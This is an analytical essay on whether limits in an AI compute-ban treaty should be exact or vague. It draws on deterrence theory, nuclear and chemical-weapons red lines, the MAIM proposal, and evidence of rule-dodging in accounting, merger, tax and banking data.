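An authority that sets an exact limit also implicitly promises to leave alone anyone who stays below it. Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him safe. A ban at 10^24 FLOP gives that assurance to a developer at 9.9 × 10^23. If the developer's run turned out to be dangerous, the authority could stop it only by breaking its promise, and other developers would then have less reason to stop at the limit. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticises early efforts against an Iranian bomb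 for focusing too much on where to draw the line. Lebovic sees this as a preference for tangible indicators, which also drew attention away from what the Soviet Union wanted during the Cold War. Negotiators could make the same mistake with AI if they spent years on the FLOP figure and never asked what a government training at nine-tenths of it was trying to build.

Leaders sometimes avoid promising to respond. In the 1950s President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that whether the United States responded to an attack on Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast, would depend on whether they saw it as the start of an attack on Taiwan. Schelling thought this commitment was less clear and persuasive than one backed by troops already on the island. He still saw some use in unpredictability. Uncertainty encourages small probes, but a country known to overreact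 occasionally may face fewer of them. He compared such overreactions to booby traps placed at random where reliable tripwires are not available.

Such reactions, like Lazear's secret patrols, don't require a vague law. An authority could publish the limit, ignore most 2 percent violations and punish a few severely. That would be hard on the unlucky violators, but nobody below the limit would have anything to fear.

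### Land grabs and the weaknesses of red lines

Some evidence that states look for gaps in each other's commitments comes from the political scientist Dan Altman's 2015 thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*. Altman collected every case since 1918 in which a state seized part of another's territory by fait accompli, meaning that it took the land and left the owner to decide whether to fight for it. He found that states in a crisis more often looked for something they could take without firing on the other side than tried to convince it that they were willing to go to war, although scholars usually describe crises as such contests of resolve. During the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, one of the thesis's two case studies, the Soviet Union closed the land routes into West Berlin and the Western powers flew over them, each leaving the other to fire first.

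The published version of the data, quoted in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, contains 112 successful land grabs between 1918 and 2016. Over the same period, only 13 publicly declared threats persuaded a state to hand over territory. *Taking Territory* (Altman 2026), a later book, finds that large conquests have become less common since 1945 while small seizures have persisted, and that the fait accompli is now the main form of conquest.

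Two-thirds of the land grabs in the thesis targeted territory whose status was unclear, either because the border was vague or because the territory was an island between two countries. This is fairly strong evidence that vague lines attract challenges, since most of the world's territory is in neither category. It isn't conclusive, because the same places may attract challengers for other reasons, such as an old ownership dispute.

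Salami tactics in the strict sense, in which one state repeatedly takes small pieces of territory from another, are rare. The territorial data contain only a handful of cases, including Germany in the 1930s, Ecuador and Peru over many decades, and the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Most states that seized a piece of land did not come back for more. This should lower one's estimate of how often one small violation leads to many more. Repeated violations may be more common with computing than with land, however, because each new generation of models gives a developer another reason to go slightly further.

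Altman identifies four weaknesses that make a red line easy to exploit. A line may be arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish it from the points on either side, or imprecise, so that nobody is sure where it runs. It may be unverifiable, because the other side can cross it unseen, or incomplete, because it leaves open another route to the same goal. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is precise, but it is arbitrary, hard to verify for small clusters, and incomplete because developers can improve their algorithms instead. The research clause in MIRI's draft closes that last gap, but its wording is imprecise and compliance is probably harder to verify. Making an authority's prohibitions more exact would address only one of the four weaknesses.

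In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman warned that clear declarations are not a complete solution and that tripwires often do more to prevent a fait accompli. A military tripwire is a small force stationed where an attacker cannot avoid fighting it. The closest equivalent for a training ban might be inspectors who live at the data centre, whom a government would have to expel before starting a forbidden run.

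### The formal case for ambiguity

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) presents an influential model of deliberate ambiguity. A big power is deciding whether to attack a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction, and the small power can keep it guessing by refusing inspections. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this ambiguity can reduce the number of weapons.

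Suppose the small power would lose 10 if attacked and 4 by building weapons. The big power gains 3 from attacking an unarmed state and loses 6 from attacking an armed one. If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed state can expect an attack. It is better off losing 4 by building weapons than losing 10 in an attack, so every state in this position arms.

Now suppose states can turn inspectors away, and that 40 percent of them would have armed in any case, perhaps for prestige. The big power cannot tell which states are armed. If it attacks, it gains 3 in six cases out of ten and loses 6 in the other four, an average loss of 0.6, so it leaves them all alone. The other 60 percent are now safe without weapons and save the 4 that weapons would have cost. Refusing inspections has cut the share of armed states from 100 percent to 40.

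The bluff works only because enough states really do arm. If just 20 percent would have armed anyway, an attack would be worth 1.2 on average and the big power would go ahead, unless some of the others armed too. The big power must also have a reasonable idea of the odds and act on them calmly. Baliga and Sjöström note that ambiguity hides information and can lead to serious mistakes. In a longer summary of the model, they add that ambiguity does not always protect the small power from attack. The right messages from the big power can help by bringing in inspectors when it most needs the information. But tough messages that make inspections more likely must also carry a higher risk that the small power arms, presumably because the big power would otherwise always talk tough.

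In this model the suspected state is ambiguous about its arsenal, while the argument about AI concerns an authority that is ambiguous about its limit. The model explains why a government under a compute ban might refuse inspections and let its rivals wonder whether it had a powerful AI system. The authority would want to prevent that, because the ban depends on inspections.

*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* is more relevant because it analyses ambiguity on the part of the state making the threat. In its model, China attacks if the United States stays neutral over Taiwan, and Taiwan spends less on its own defence if the United States promises protection. Deterrence is strongest when the United States is ambiguous "in the Ellsberg sense", meaning that nobody can put odds on what it will do. Each side then prepares for the answer it would like least, so China behaves as if the Americans would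 fight and Taiwan behaves as if they wouldn't.

An AI authority might similarly want potential violators to expect a strike, and member governments to keep paying for their own monitoring as if no strike would come. The argument assumes that both groups are pessimistic. A government that badly wanted a larger model might instead persuade itself that the authority would do nothing. Schelling thought that the Korean War may have begun this way, as an incident that its planners hoped was too small to provoke an American response. A government might also mistake another's lawful project for a violation and attack it.

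The Taiwan model also concerns ambiguity about the response, which is compatible with an exact prohibition. An authority can publish a limit of 10^24 FLOP and refuse to say whether it would answer a violation with a fine, a trade embargo or sabotage. The violator and everyone else would still know that it had crossed the limit.

### Two American red lines

The United States tried roughly this combination with Pakistan in 1984. Most reactors and uranium bombs need enriched uranium, which has a higher proportion of the isotope that splits most easily. Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, had told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, enough for reactor fuel but far below bomb grade. Declassified papers in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) show that American officials agreed on this limit, then argued about what to threaten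 if Pakistan exceeded it. The Pentagon preferred to warn of the "gravest impact". Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, wanted to say plainly that aid would stop, because vaguer wording might lead Zia to expect aid even if Pakistan began stockpiling weapons.

In his letter to Zia that September, President Reagan wrote that enrichment above 5 percent would have the same significance as other forbidden activities, such as reprocessing nuclear fuel without international safeguards. He did not explicitly threaten a penalty. But according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive, American officials had told Pakistan in May that those other activities would oblige the United States to end its aid, so Zia could have worked out the penalty from the two messages together. His reply did not mention the 5 percent limit.

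According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Adelman wrote in June 1986 that Zia had "lied to us again" about the limit. A newspaper report in CIA files later put Pakistan's enrichment at 93.5 percent. Because the limit was an exact number, it was easy to say how Pakistan had violated it. But the United States was sending weapons through Pakistan to fighters in Afghanistan, and it valued that route more than the limit. This is probably why the threat was worded softly, since officials who were ready to cut off aid could easily have said so.

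The American red line in the Syrian civil war was vaguer. On 20 August 2012, President Obama told reporters that the line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said that this would change his calculus and that there would be "enormous consequences". He did not specify how many weapons would count or what the consequences would be.

Reports of small chemical attacks followed over the next few months. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with "varying degrees of confidence", that Syria's government had probably used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. By June the White House was confident that the government had used chemical weapons several times, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. Obama promised the opposition more military support but ordered no strikes. These events closely fit Schelling's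 account of probing, although nobody outside the Syrian government knows whether its commanders were deliberately testing the American response. Clearer wording might have helped, but analysts would still have needed months to establish what had happened.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, while other estimates were lower. There was no longer any doubt that chemical weapons had been used on a large scale, and the United States blamed the Syrian government. Obama prepared to strike, but Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and he then asked Congress for approval. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

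People who call the red line a bluff tend to overlook those 1,300 tonnes, which no airstrike could have removed so safely. But chemical attacks continued. International inspectors found evidence of repeated attacks from the spring of 2014 with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that Syria had been allowed to keep. These attacks were clearly illegal, because the Convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon. The United States did not respond with force until April 2017, when President Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on a Syrian airbase after sarin killed more than eighty people in Khan Shaykhun. A year later, American, British and French forces bombed three sites after a chlorine attack killed more than forty people in Douma.

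By then the Syrian government could have inferred an unofficial limit from what its opponents had punished. Those opponents seemed to tolerate small chlorine attacks but might respond with missiles to sarin or to dozens of deaths in one place. The essay *What are Putin's red lines?*, reposted by Almendron, uses Obama's statement to argue that red lines are almost never fixed, because what a state will accept can change quickly. Developers under a compute ban could infer an unofficial limit in the same way. If the authority let several runs of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP pass, developers would start to plan around that figure regardless of the treaty's limit.

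### Deterrence between rival AI powers

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a scheme with no central authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that the United States and China can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

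Each government would have to judge for itself when a rival had gone too far. The trigger is a "destabilizing" AI project that could upset the balance of power, but the paper doesn't define this exactly. Its appendix names some critical capabilities, including expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. In a post on X, Hendrycks gave the more concrete example of thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help.

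MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) regards the lack of clear red lines that a rival could monitor as the main problem with the scheme. Fully automated research is a very late red line, since a country that reached it might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could react. It is also hard to tell when a country has reached it, because AI systems take over research gradually and each new model speeds up the work a little more than the last. A rival that tolerated AIs doing 60 percent of a laboratory's research would find it awkward to start a conflict over 65 percent.

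MIRI also finds problems with moving the line back to the abilities that make automated research possible. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research as well, so a ban on one would also restrict the other. Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities, and they can improve the model considerably after training. A foreign government would have to track all this through spies.

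On timing, Hendrycks replies that automated research would probably take months to produce superintelligence, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it in that time. On monitoring, *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, so they wouldn't have to rely on spies. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity that it needs the inspections to detect. But a state could avoid this problem by threatening something visible, such as a power station. MIRI accepts that this might be the only option short of war, but it knows of no precedent and expects governments to resist the blackmail.

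The threat may also fail to deter anyone. Developers can restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. MIRI's author took part in exercises where players acted as the American and Chinese governments, and reports that they commonly sabotaged each other's projects and kept developing AI at a slower pace. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that leaders could come to treat sabotage as a routine setback.

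MIRI allows that uncertainty might make the scheme work better than this. Leaders who dislike risk may avoid a project that has a good chance of ending in sabotage, even if its expected value is high. But leaders who can't tell how close a rival's project is to completion may assume the worst and either strike first or hurry to finish their own.

MIRI would solve this by drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres, which a rival could observe in time to respond. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. States would also be threatening force over buildings full of chips that, in many cases, their owners would have used for harmless work.

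## Experiments and surveys on responses to precise and imprecise rules

Supporters of vague limits assume that people work around exact ones and become more careful when they don't know where the limit is. Researchers have tested this most directly in accounting. American accounting standards have relied heavily on numerical tests, while international ones leave more to judgement, and both apply to companies with strong reasons to hide their debts. The best-known of these is Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001.

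### Enron and the 3 percent test

Enron did much of its business through special purpose entities, which are separate companies or partnerships with a single narrow purpose. If Enron had to treat an entity as its own, the entity's debts went on Enron's balance sheet. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, describes two conditions for keeping those debts off. The first was a rule that an owner independent of Enron had to invest an amount equal to at least 3 percent of the entity's assets and keep that money at risk. The second was a standard that the same owner had to control the entity.

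Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, originally meant the 3 percent figure as a minimum and held that the right amount depended on the circumstances. In a 2005 report, SEC staff acknowledged that people generally treated 3 percent as enough in practice.

In 1997 Enron wanted to buy a Californian pension fund out of a joint partnership for $383 million without taking the partnership's debts onto its own books. It helped one of its employees set up an entity called Chewco to buy the pension fund's share. To keep the debts off Enron's books, Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity. No outside investor came forward, so Barclays Bank supplied $11.4 million under documents that called the interest "yield", which let the bank describe the money as a loan while Enron described it as equity. This was not unusual at the time.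 But Barclays also insisted on $6.6 million in cash as security, so more than half of its money was never at risk and Chewco did not meet the equity requirement. Enron left the debts out anyway. When it corrected its accounts in 2001, including Chewco and the partnership added between $561 million and $711 million to its reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000.

Enron, which critics of bright lines often cite, broke the rule in the Chewco deal, and the 3 percent threshold made the breach easy to prove. Powers and colleagues could state Chewco's shortfall in dollars, but they were much less sure about control, concluding only that changes to Chewco's structure "may have been sufficient" to satisfy that condition. However, the 3 percent test seems to have required too little. With another $6.6 million of outside money truly at risk, Enron could probably have lawfully kept $711 million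 of debt off its 1997 balance sheet, even though it had guaranteed Chewco's largest loan.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards, replaced the test in 2003. It set the new threshold at 10 percent, and IAS Plus' *FASB adopts new VIE (ex-SPE) consolidation rules* reports that auditors had to look further even when an entity met it. The FASB also introduced a calculation of who would bear an entity's expected losses, but banks got around that too. Many sponsored entities that financed themselves with short-term debt. A 2009 article on Mondaq, a legal news site, explains that outsiders held notes designed to absorb the expected losses, so the outsiders counted as the main beneficiaries and the banks kept the entities off their books.

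In 2009 the FASB stopped letting a calculation determine whether a company must include another entity in its consolidated accounts. Under the new rule, described in Deloitte's *Briefing Document*, a company must include an entity if it controls the entity's most significant activities and has a stake in its gains or losses, and it must keep reassessing whether it does. American tax officials went in the opposite direction when they settled on a 25 percent test for companies moving abroad.

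### Managers, auditors and leases

Most of the experiments concern leases. A company that leases an aircraft for nearly all of its useful life has in effect bought it on credit. From 1976, American companies had to record such a lease as a debt if, among other tests, it covered at least 75 percent of the asset's life or the payments were worth at least 90 percent of its value. According to the SEC's staff, many companies immediately began rewriting their leases to avoid this, with help from paid advisers. In 2005 the staff still found leases clustering just short of the limits, and attributed this to the all-or-nothing accounting rule. The rule resembles the sudden jump in punishment that Calfee and Craswell identified as the source of over-caution under vague law.

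The staff estimated that American companies had committed to $1.25 trillion of lease payments that did not appear on their balance sheets. This figure overstates the amount of avoidance because it includes ordinary short leases not designed to avoid anything.

*Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) reports a survey in which 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms described 515 cases where they believed a client had tried to manipulate its reported earnings. Managers tended to structure transactions to fit a standard if it was precise. If it was imprecise, they were more likely to leave the transaction as it was and exploit the loose wording. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers matched their method to the standard in this way. The survey can't establish which kind of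 standard leads to more manipulation overall, because auditors could report only the attempts they noticed.

In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) ran an experiment in which nearly 100 American financial executives decided how to report hypothetical leases. The researchers varied the precision of the standard and the strength of the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. Executives with the less precise standard reported less aggressively, meaning they were less inclined to keep a lease off the balance sheet. *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), from the economic consultancy Brattle, suggests that fear of litigation may explain such results. If so, they fit the theory that moderate uncertainty makes people more cautious. But the executives were classifying leases that someone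 else had drawn up, so they could not redesign a deal as the managers in Nelson's survey did.

Two further experiments suggest when vagueness helps. In *Effects of the type of accounting standards and motivation*, a study of 96 accounting students, those with a motive to report aggressively did so more often under rules than under principles. In *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, Jamal and Tan (2010) gave experienced financial managers an incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet, and varied both the standard and the auditor. A principles-based standard restrained the managers only if their auditor also thought in terms of principles. Under an AI agreement, a vague ban might do little unless inspectors were willing to reject a training run that broke no specific limit.

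Evidence from companies' actual accounts is less consistent. Collins and colleagues (2012), in *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards*, compared Fortune Global 500 companies that used American standards with similar ones that used international standards. Their results for 2007 to 2009 agreed with those of Agoglia and colleagues. *The standard-setters' toolkit*, however, found little effect among retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Australia and Britain switched to international standards during the study, but neither dropping bright-line tests nor explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle materially increased the use of balance-sheet treatment.

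A study that covers a change of standards is probably better evidence of the change's effects than a comparison of companies in different countries, although two industries may not represent the rest. Companies and auditors may have kept using the old percentages as a rule of thumb, which would fit Jamal and Tan's result. If an authority replaced a published limit of 10^24 FLOP with a vague ban, developers and inspectors might also keep using 10^24. Accounting bodies eventually broadened the lease rule, and listed companies must now put nearly every lease longer than a year on the balance sheet.

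### Self-serving readings of vague rules

People may read a vague standard cautiously or generously, depending on how much they fear a lawsuit. *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) compared rules and standards in a series of experiments. The two had similar effects on compliance by themselves, and produced different behaviour only when participants also had information about social norms. The effect of vagueness therefore seems to depend on what people think others consider acceptable, rather than simply making them more careful or more selfish.

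*Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) provides more direct evidence of self-interested interpretation. The study found that people used the "wiggle room" in an ambiguous rule to break it when this benefited them, and that ambiguity also weakened the social norm of following the rule. The weakened norm could be the more serious problem among a few competing AI developers, because a laboratory that sees a rival get away with a generous reading of "materially" has a good reason to adopt the same reading.

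### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

A randomised trial of drink-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan covered 183 police stations in 11 districts, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Some stations put all their checkpoints at the location they considered best, while others rotated them among three locations. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy reports that stations held checkpoints one to three times a week, from 7pm to 10pm, for one to three months.

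Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) found in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* that rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, even though they were at the most promising sites. Banerjee's (2017) public registry entry for the trial gives the period as a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it.

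The researchers explain the difference with a model in which drivers learn by experience which roads to use, so those who kept meeting police on one road could switch to another. They calculated that police should make half their checks on roads where they would expect less drink-driving. A 2024 version of *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* adds that learning takes time, so police may also do well to concentrate on the best location until drivers notice.

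The trial tested the predictability of enforcement rather than the vagueness of the law. The legal alcohol limit was public throughout, and drivers were uncertain only about where they might meet the police, as in Lazear's theory of announced enforcement. The trial therefore supports unpredictable inspections under a published compute limit. These might work better on data centres than on roads, because a large training run can last for months, while a drunk driver passes a checkpoint in seconds. But a government that learned which of its clusters the inspectors never visited could move its training there.

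### Groups that need to know where the danger starts

Uncertainty can be more damaging when several parties have to act together. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, used a game in which members of a group can each contribute to a common fund. If the total falls short of a threshold, everyone suffers a loss. When players knew the threshold, the vast majority of groups reached it. Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

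An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten players must together contribute 100 units, or each loses 20. If everyone gives 10, a player who holds back one unit saves 1 and loses 20, so nobody holds back. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 150. Within that range, each extra unit reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. This is worth 0.2 to the player who gives it and 2 to the group, but it costs the player 1. Each player does better by keeping the unit, although the group would be better off if everyone gave more.

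A little uncertainty need not cause this. If the threshold lies between 95 and 105, each unit contributed reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 2 to the player, so contributing is worthwhile again. In this example, cooperation breaks down once the range is more than 20 units wide. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived a similar dividing line and found that groups' behaviour was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty near that line.

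In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when players knew the threshold. Uncertainty did the most harm when players knew neither the threshold nor how likely each possible value was. Groups did better when players signalled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly. Players who are unsure of the threshold also tend to pledge less than they propose and then give less than they pledged, though they still contribute more than they would if there were no threshold.

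These results favour clear lines for coordination, but the threshold in the game is a danger point, and nobody can choose where it lies. An authority can publish a limit of 10^24 FLOP without knowing how much computation makes a system dangerous. Climate negotiators similarly agreed to limit warming to 2 degrees, a figure that Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) trace to the Copenhagen Accord. If the experiments are a good guide, fear of disaster alone won't hold an AI agreement together while the danger point is so uncertain, because each government could reason that its own slightly larger run is unlikely to be the fatal one. A published limit with a sanction would give each government a more definite reason to stop.

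The game also differs from a compute ban because a group that contributes exactly the required amount has solved its problem, while a developer that trains just below a legal limit may still be building something dangerous. The game is more like governments deciding whether to join in a punishment, where a published number can serve as a focal point.

### Applying the results to companies and governments

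In most of these experiments, people made decisions without professional help. A large AI developer would have lawyers and engineers to search for gaps in an exact limit, so it would probably exploit them more thoroughly than laboratory participants do. Setting up Chewco took a bank, a law firm and several weeks of work, which a short experiment could not reproduce.

Lawyers could also make a vague standard less intimidating. The executives in the lease experiment had to decide for themselves how a regulator might react, whereas the lawyers Raskolnikov describes gradually agree on what a vague law allows. A vague ban might therefore make developers cautious in its first year but have much less effect by its fifth. Repeated dealings might also help a small group of governments cooperate, since they could signal their intentions early and notice who was not contributing.

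High stakes probably affect companies and governments differently. Executives fear lawsuits because courts can make their companies pay, a threat that a nuclear-armed government does not face.

The experiments also mostly measure average behaviour, which matters less to an AI authority than what the most dangerous developer does. A 17 percent fall in night accidents is an excellent result for a police force, even though many people still drive drunk.

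## Clustering below legal thresholds in tax, merger and banking data

Economists have looked for bunching at legal thresholds in real-world data from tax returns, merger announcements and speed cameras.

### How to measure bunching

Suppose a country audits firms more closely once their annual revenue passes €6 million. An economist groups the firms into revenue bands €100,000 wide and finds about 100 in each band, except near the threshold.

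| Revenue (€ million) | Firms expected | Firms counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 to 5.9 | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| 5.9 to 6.0 | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| 6.0 to 6.1 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 6.1 to 6.2 | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| 6.2 to 6.3 | 100 | 90 | −10 |

There are 80 more firms than expected below the threshold and 80 fewer above it. The economist estimates the expected numbers by fitting a smooth curve to the counts outside the steps around €6 million, then using it to predict how many firms would have been in those steps without the threshold. Choosing how many steps to leave out takes some judgement. A common method is to extend the excluded range upwards until the number of missing firms matches the number of extra ones, which assumes that the threshold didn't put any firms out of business.

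An €80,000 revenue range would normally contain 80 firms. If every firm just above the threshold had moved below it, the furthest would have cut its revenue by €80,000. But 60 of the 100 firms expected in the first step above the threshold stayed there, although a small cut would have spared them the extra audits. If 60 percent also stayed at higher revenues, the firms that moved came from a range €200,000 wide (€80,000 ÷ 0.4). The counts return to normal at €6.3 million, so few firms can have come from more than €300,000 above the threshold.

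The table doesn't identify the firms that moved. The two steps below the threshold contain 280 firms, and about 200 of them would have been there anyway. It also doesn't show whether the other 80 sold less, hid some of their sales or split themselves in two, or whether their behaviour harmed anyone.

### Spanish firms and the large-taxpayer unit

The invented country resembles Spain, whose tax authority set up a special unit in 1995 to monitor firms with revenue above €6 million. Firms on either side of the threshold pay the same taxes and file the same paperwork, but the special unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found in *Under the Radar* that firms bunch below the threshold to avoid the unit's auditors.

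An earlier version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), covers 285,570 firms that reported revenue of between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. Firms in the affected range cut their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or about 1.6 percent. After allowing for firms that didn't respond, the estimate rises to between €276,000 and €520,000. These figures come from the same calculation as the €200,000 and €300,000 in the example, so they indicate how much firms would cut their reported revenue to avoid the auditors. A typical firm that started closer to the threshold probably cut less.

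Most of the response seems to have been misreporting. Firms just below €6 million reported lower wages but higher spending on materials, as a share of revenue, than firms just above, as one would expect if they were concealing sales, exaggerating deductible purchases and paying some wages off the books. If they had really held back their sales, they would have been unusually productive for their size and would have spent a smaller share of revenue on both. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez caution that the pattern doesn't identify a causal effect, but conclude that a real fall in production can't explain it alone.

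Bunching was strongest in industries where auditors could most easily check sales. Firms in metal manufacturing, transport and specialised construction sell mainly to other businesses, so auditors can compare their reported sales with the buyers' accounts. The average cut in reported sales in these industries was between €110,000 and €150,000. It was only €60,000 to €70,000 among retailers, restaurants and hotels, whose customers rarely keep receipts. Heavy bunching below a monitoring threshold can therefore be a sign that firms take the monitoring seriously.

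Spain also taxed small companies' profits at a rate 5 percentage points lower, below a separate revenue threshold. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching at that threshold, even among profitable firms. They infer that many firms consider the special unit's attention very costly. The threshold for the lower rate changed several times, from €1.5 million in 1995 to €8 million in 2007, which may have made it harder to plan around.

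The €6 million threshold never changed, but the number of firms above it rose from 11,107 to 34,923 by 2007, largely because of inflation and growth. The unit's staff barely grew over that time. Cheaper chips would similarly add to inspectors' work under a fixed compute limit.

### Mergers that nobody has to report

Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait before completing it. Small mergers are exempt because they are assumed to be unlikely to raise serious competition concerns (*Stealth Mergers*, 2024). A harmful merger that is exempt from notification is still illegal, but the agencies may never hear about it.

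In 2001 the minimum deal size for mandatory US merger notification rose abruptly from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still required notification. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group but not among the larger deals. Wollmann concludes that the prospect of review had been deterring competitors from merging. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the change led to mergers affecting more than $50 billion of output over the next ten years.

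Wollmann was measuring what companies did once they were exempt, and did not use the bunching method. One reason, according to Wollmann's online appendix (2018), is that companies like round prices and Congress had chosen a round threshold, so a spike at $50 million would have appeared whatever the law said. The data contain 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only 5 to 10 in each of the nearby $100,000 bands.

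Whether the extra mergers did any harm is disputed. In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) objects that Wollmann identified competitors by broad industry codes, so two companies with the same code may not compete at all. Some of the new deals may have been harmless but discouraged until then by the cost and uncertainty of a review. The agencies also blocked very few mergers, about 13 a year before the change and 9 after, so it's unclear from these figures whether many of the extra deals would have failed a review. Wollmann accepts that the study doesn't establish that the higher threshold did more harm than good. A later comparison of industries over two decades, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, also associates the change with more deals within the same industry and more repeat buyers, but with very different effects in manufacturing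 and services.

Since 2005 the agencies have adjusted the threshold every year in line with national income, which makes it easier to distinguish bunching below the threshold from a preference for round numbers. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) report about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the threshold. In a 2021 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they write that they examined American deals from 2001 to 2019 and found that the cluster moved each year with the threshold. They found no cluster at the following year's threshold, or among hotel and property deals, which never require notification.

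Companies seem to keep the price down through the terms of their contracts. Deals just below the threshold more often include earnouts, which are later payments that depend on how the acquired business performs and give the buyer some freedom in valuing the deal. Buyers in these deals pay a lower premium, but more often keep the seller's chief executive on and extend the directors' insurance. The law made this easier because the threshold did not count debt, deferred pay or later payments to sellers. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* notes that many unreported acquisitions by the five largest technology companies would have needed notification if it had.

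Kepler and colleagues also found some evidence of harm. Deals just below the threshold were more likely to be between direct competitors, especially in the same state and in industries with few firms. Rivals' share prices rose when such deals were announced, perhaps because investors expected weaker competition, or because they hoped the rivals would be bought next. The prices of affected retail products also rose, which is harder to explain without weaker competition.

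The Act already forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification. Wollmann gives this in an appendix as a reason to expect little bunching at $50 million, since offenders would presumably face very large penalties. A 40 percent excess suggests that the ban hasn't worked very well, perhaps because a company can usually give a business reason for an earnout.

Exempt companies also tell the public less. Wollmann's later study found that about 60 percent of more than 123,000 mergers had no published price. After 2001, deals without a published price grew by nearly 50 percent relative to the others, and antitrust lawyers were warning clients that announcements could attract the agencies' attention. A developer below a compute-reporting threshold would have a similar reason to stop publishing details of its training runs. The merger threshold is now $134 million, far above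 the earlier $50 million (Wollmann, *How to Get Away with Merger*), and was last raised on 17 February 2026 (Lindsay, Stilson and colleagues, 2026, *Increase in HSR Reportability Thresholds and Filing Fees and Other HSR Developments*).

### Cash deposits below $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. A customer may legally deposit $9,000, but splitting $18,000 into two $9,000 deposits to prevent a report is a crime in itself, called structuring, even if the money is lawful and the customer has paid all the tax due on it. Tax Controversy 360's *Taxpayer Advocate Questions IRS CID's Narrow Reading* (2017) defines structuring as setting up a transaction to evade the reporting requirement.

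A customer who keeps cash deposits under $10,000 to avoid a bank report can have the same records as one who does so for innocent reasons. A shopkeeper, for example, may take in about $9,000 a week, or may have insurance that covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the premises. Investigators who see only the deposits have to guess the purpose, and under civil forfeiture they could seize the money without first convicting anyone.

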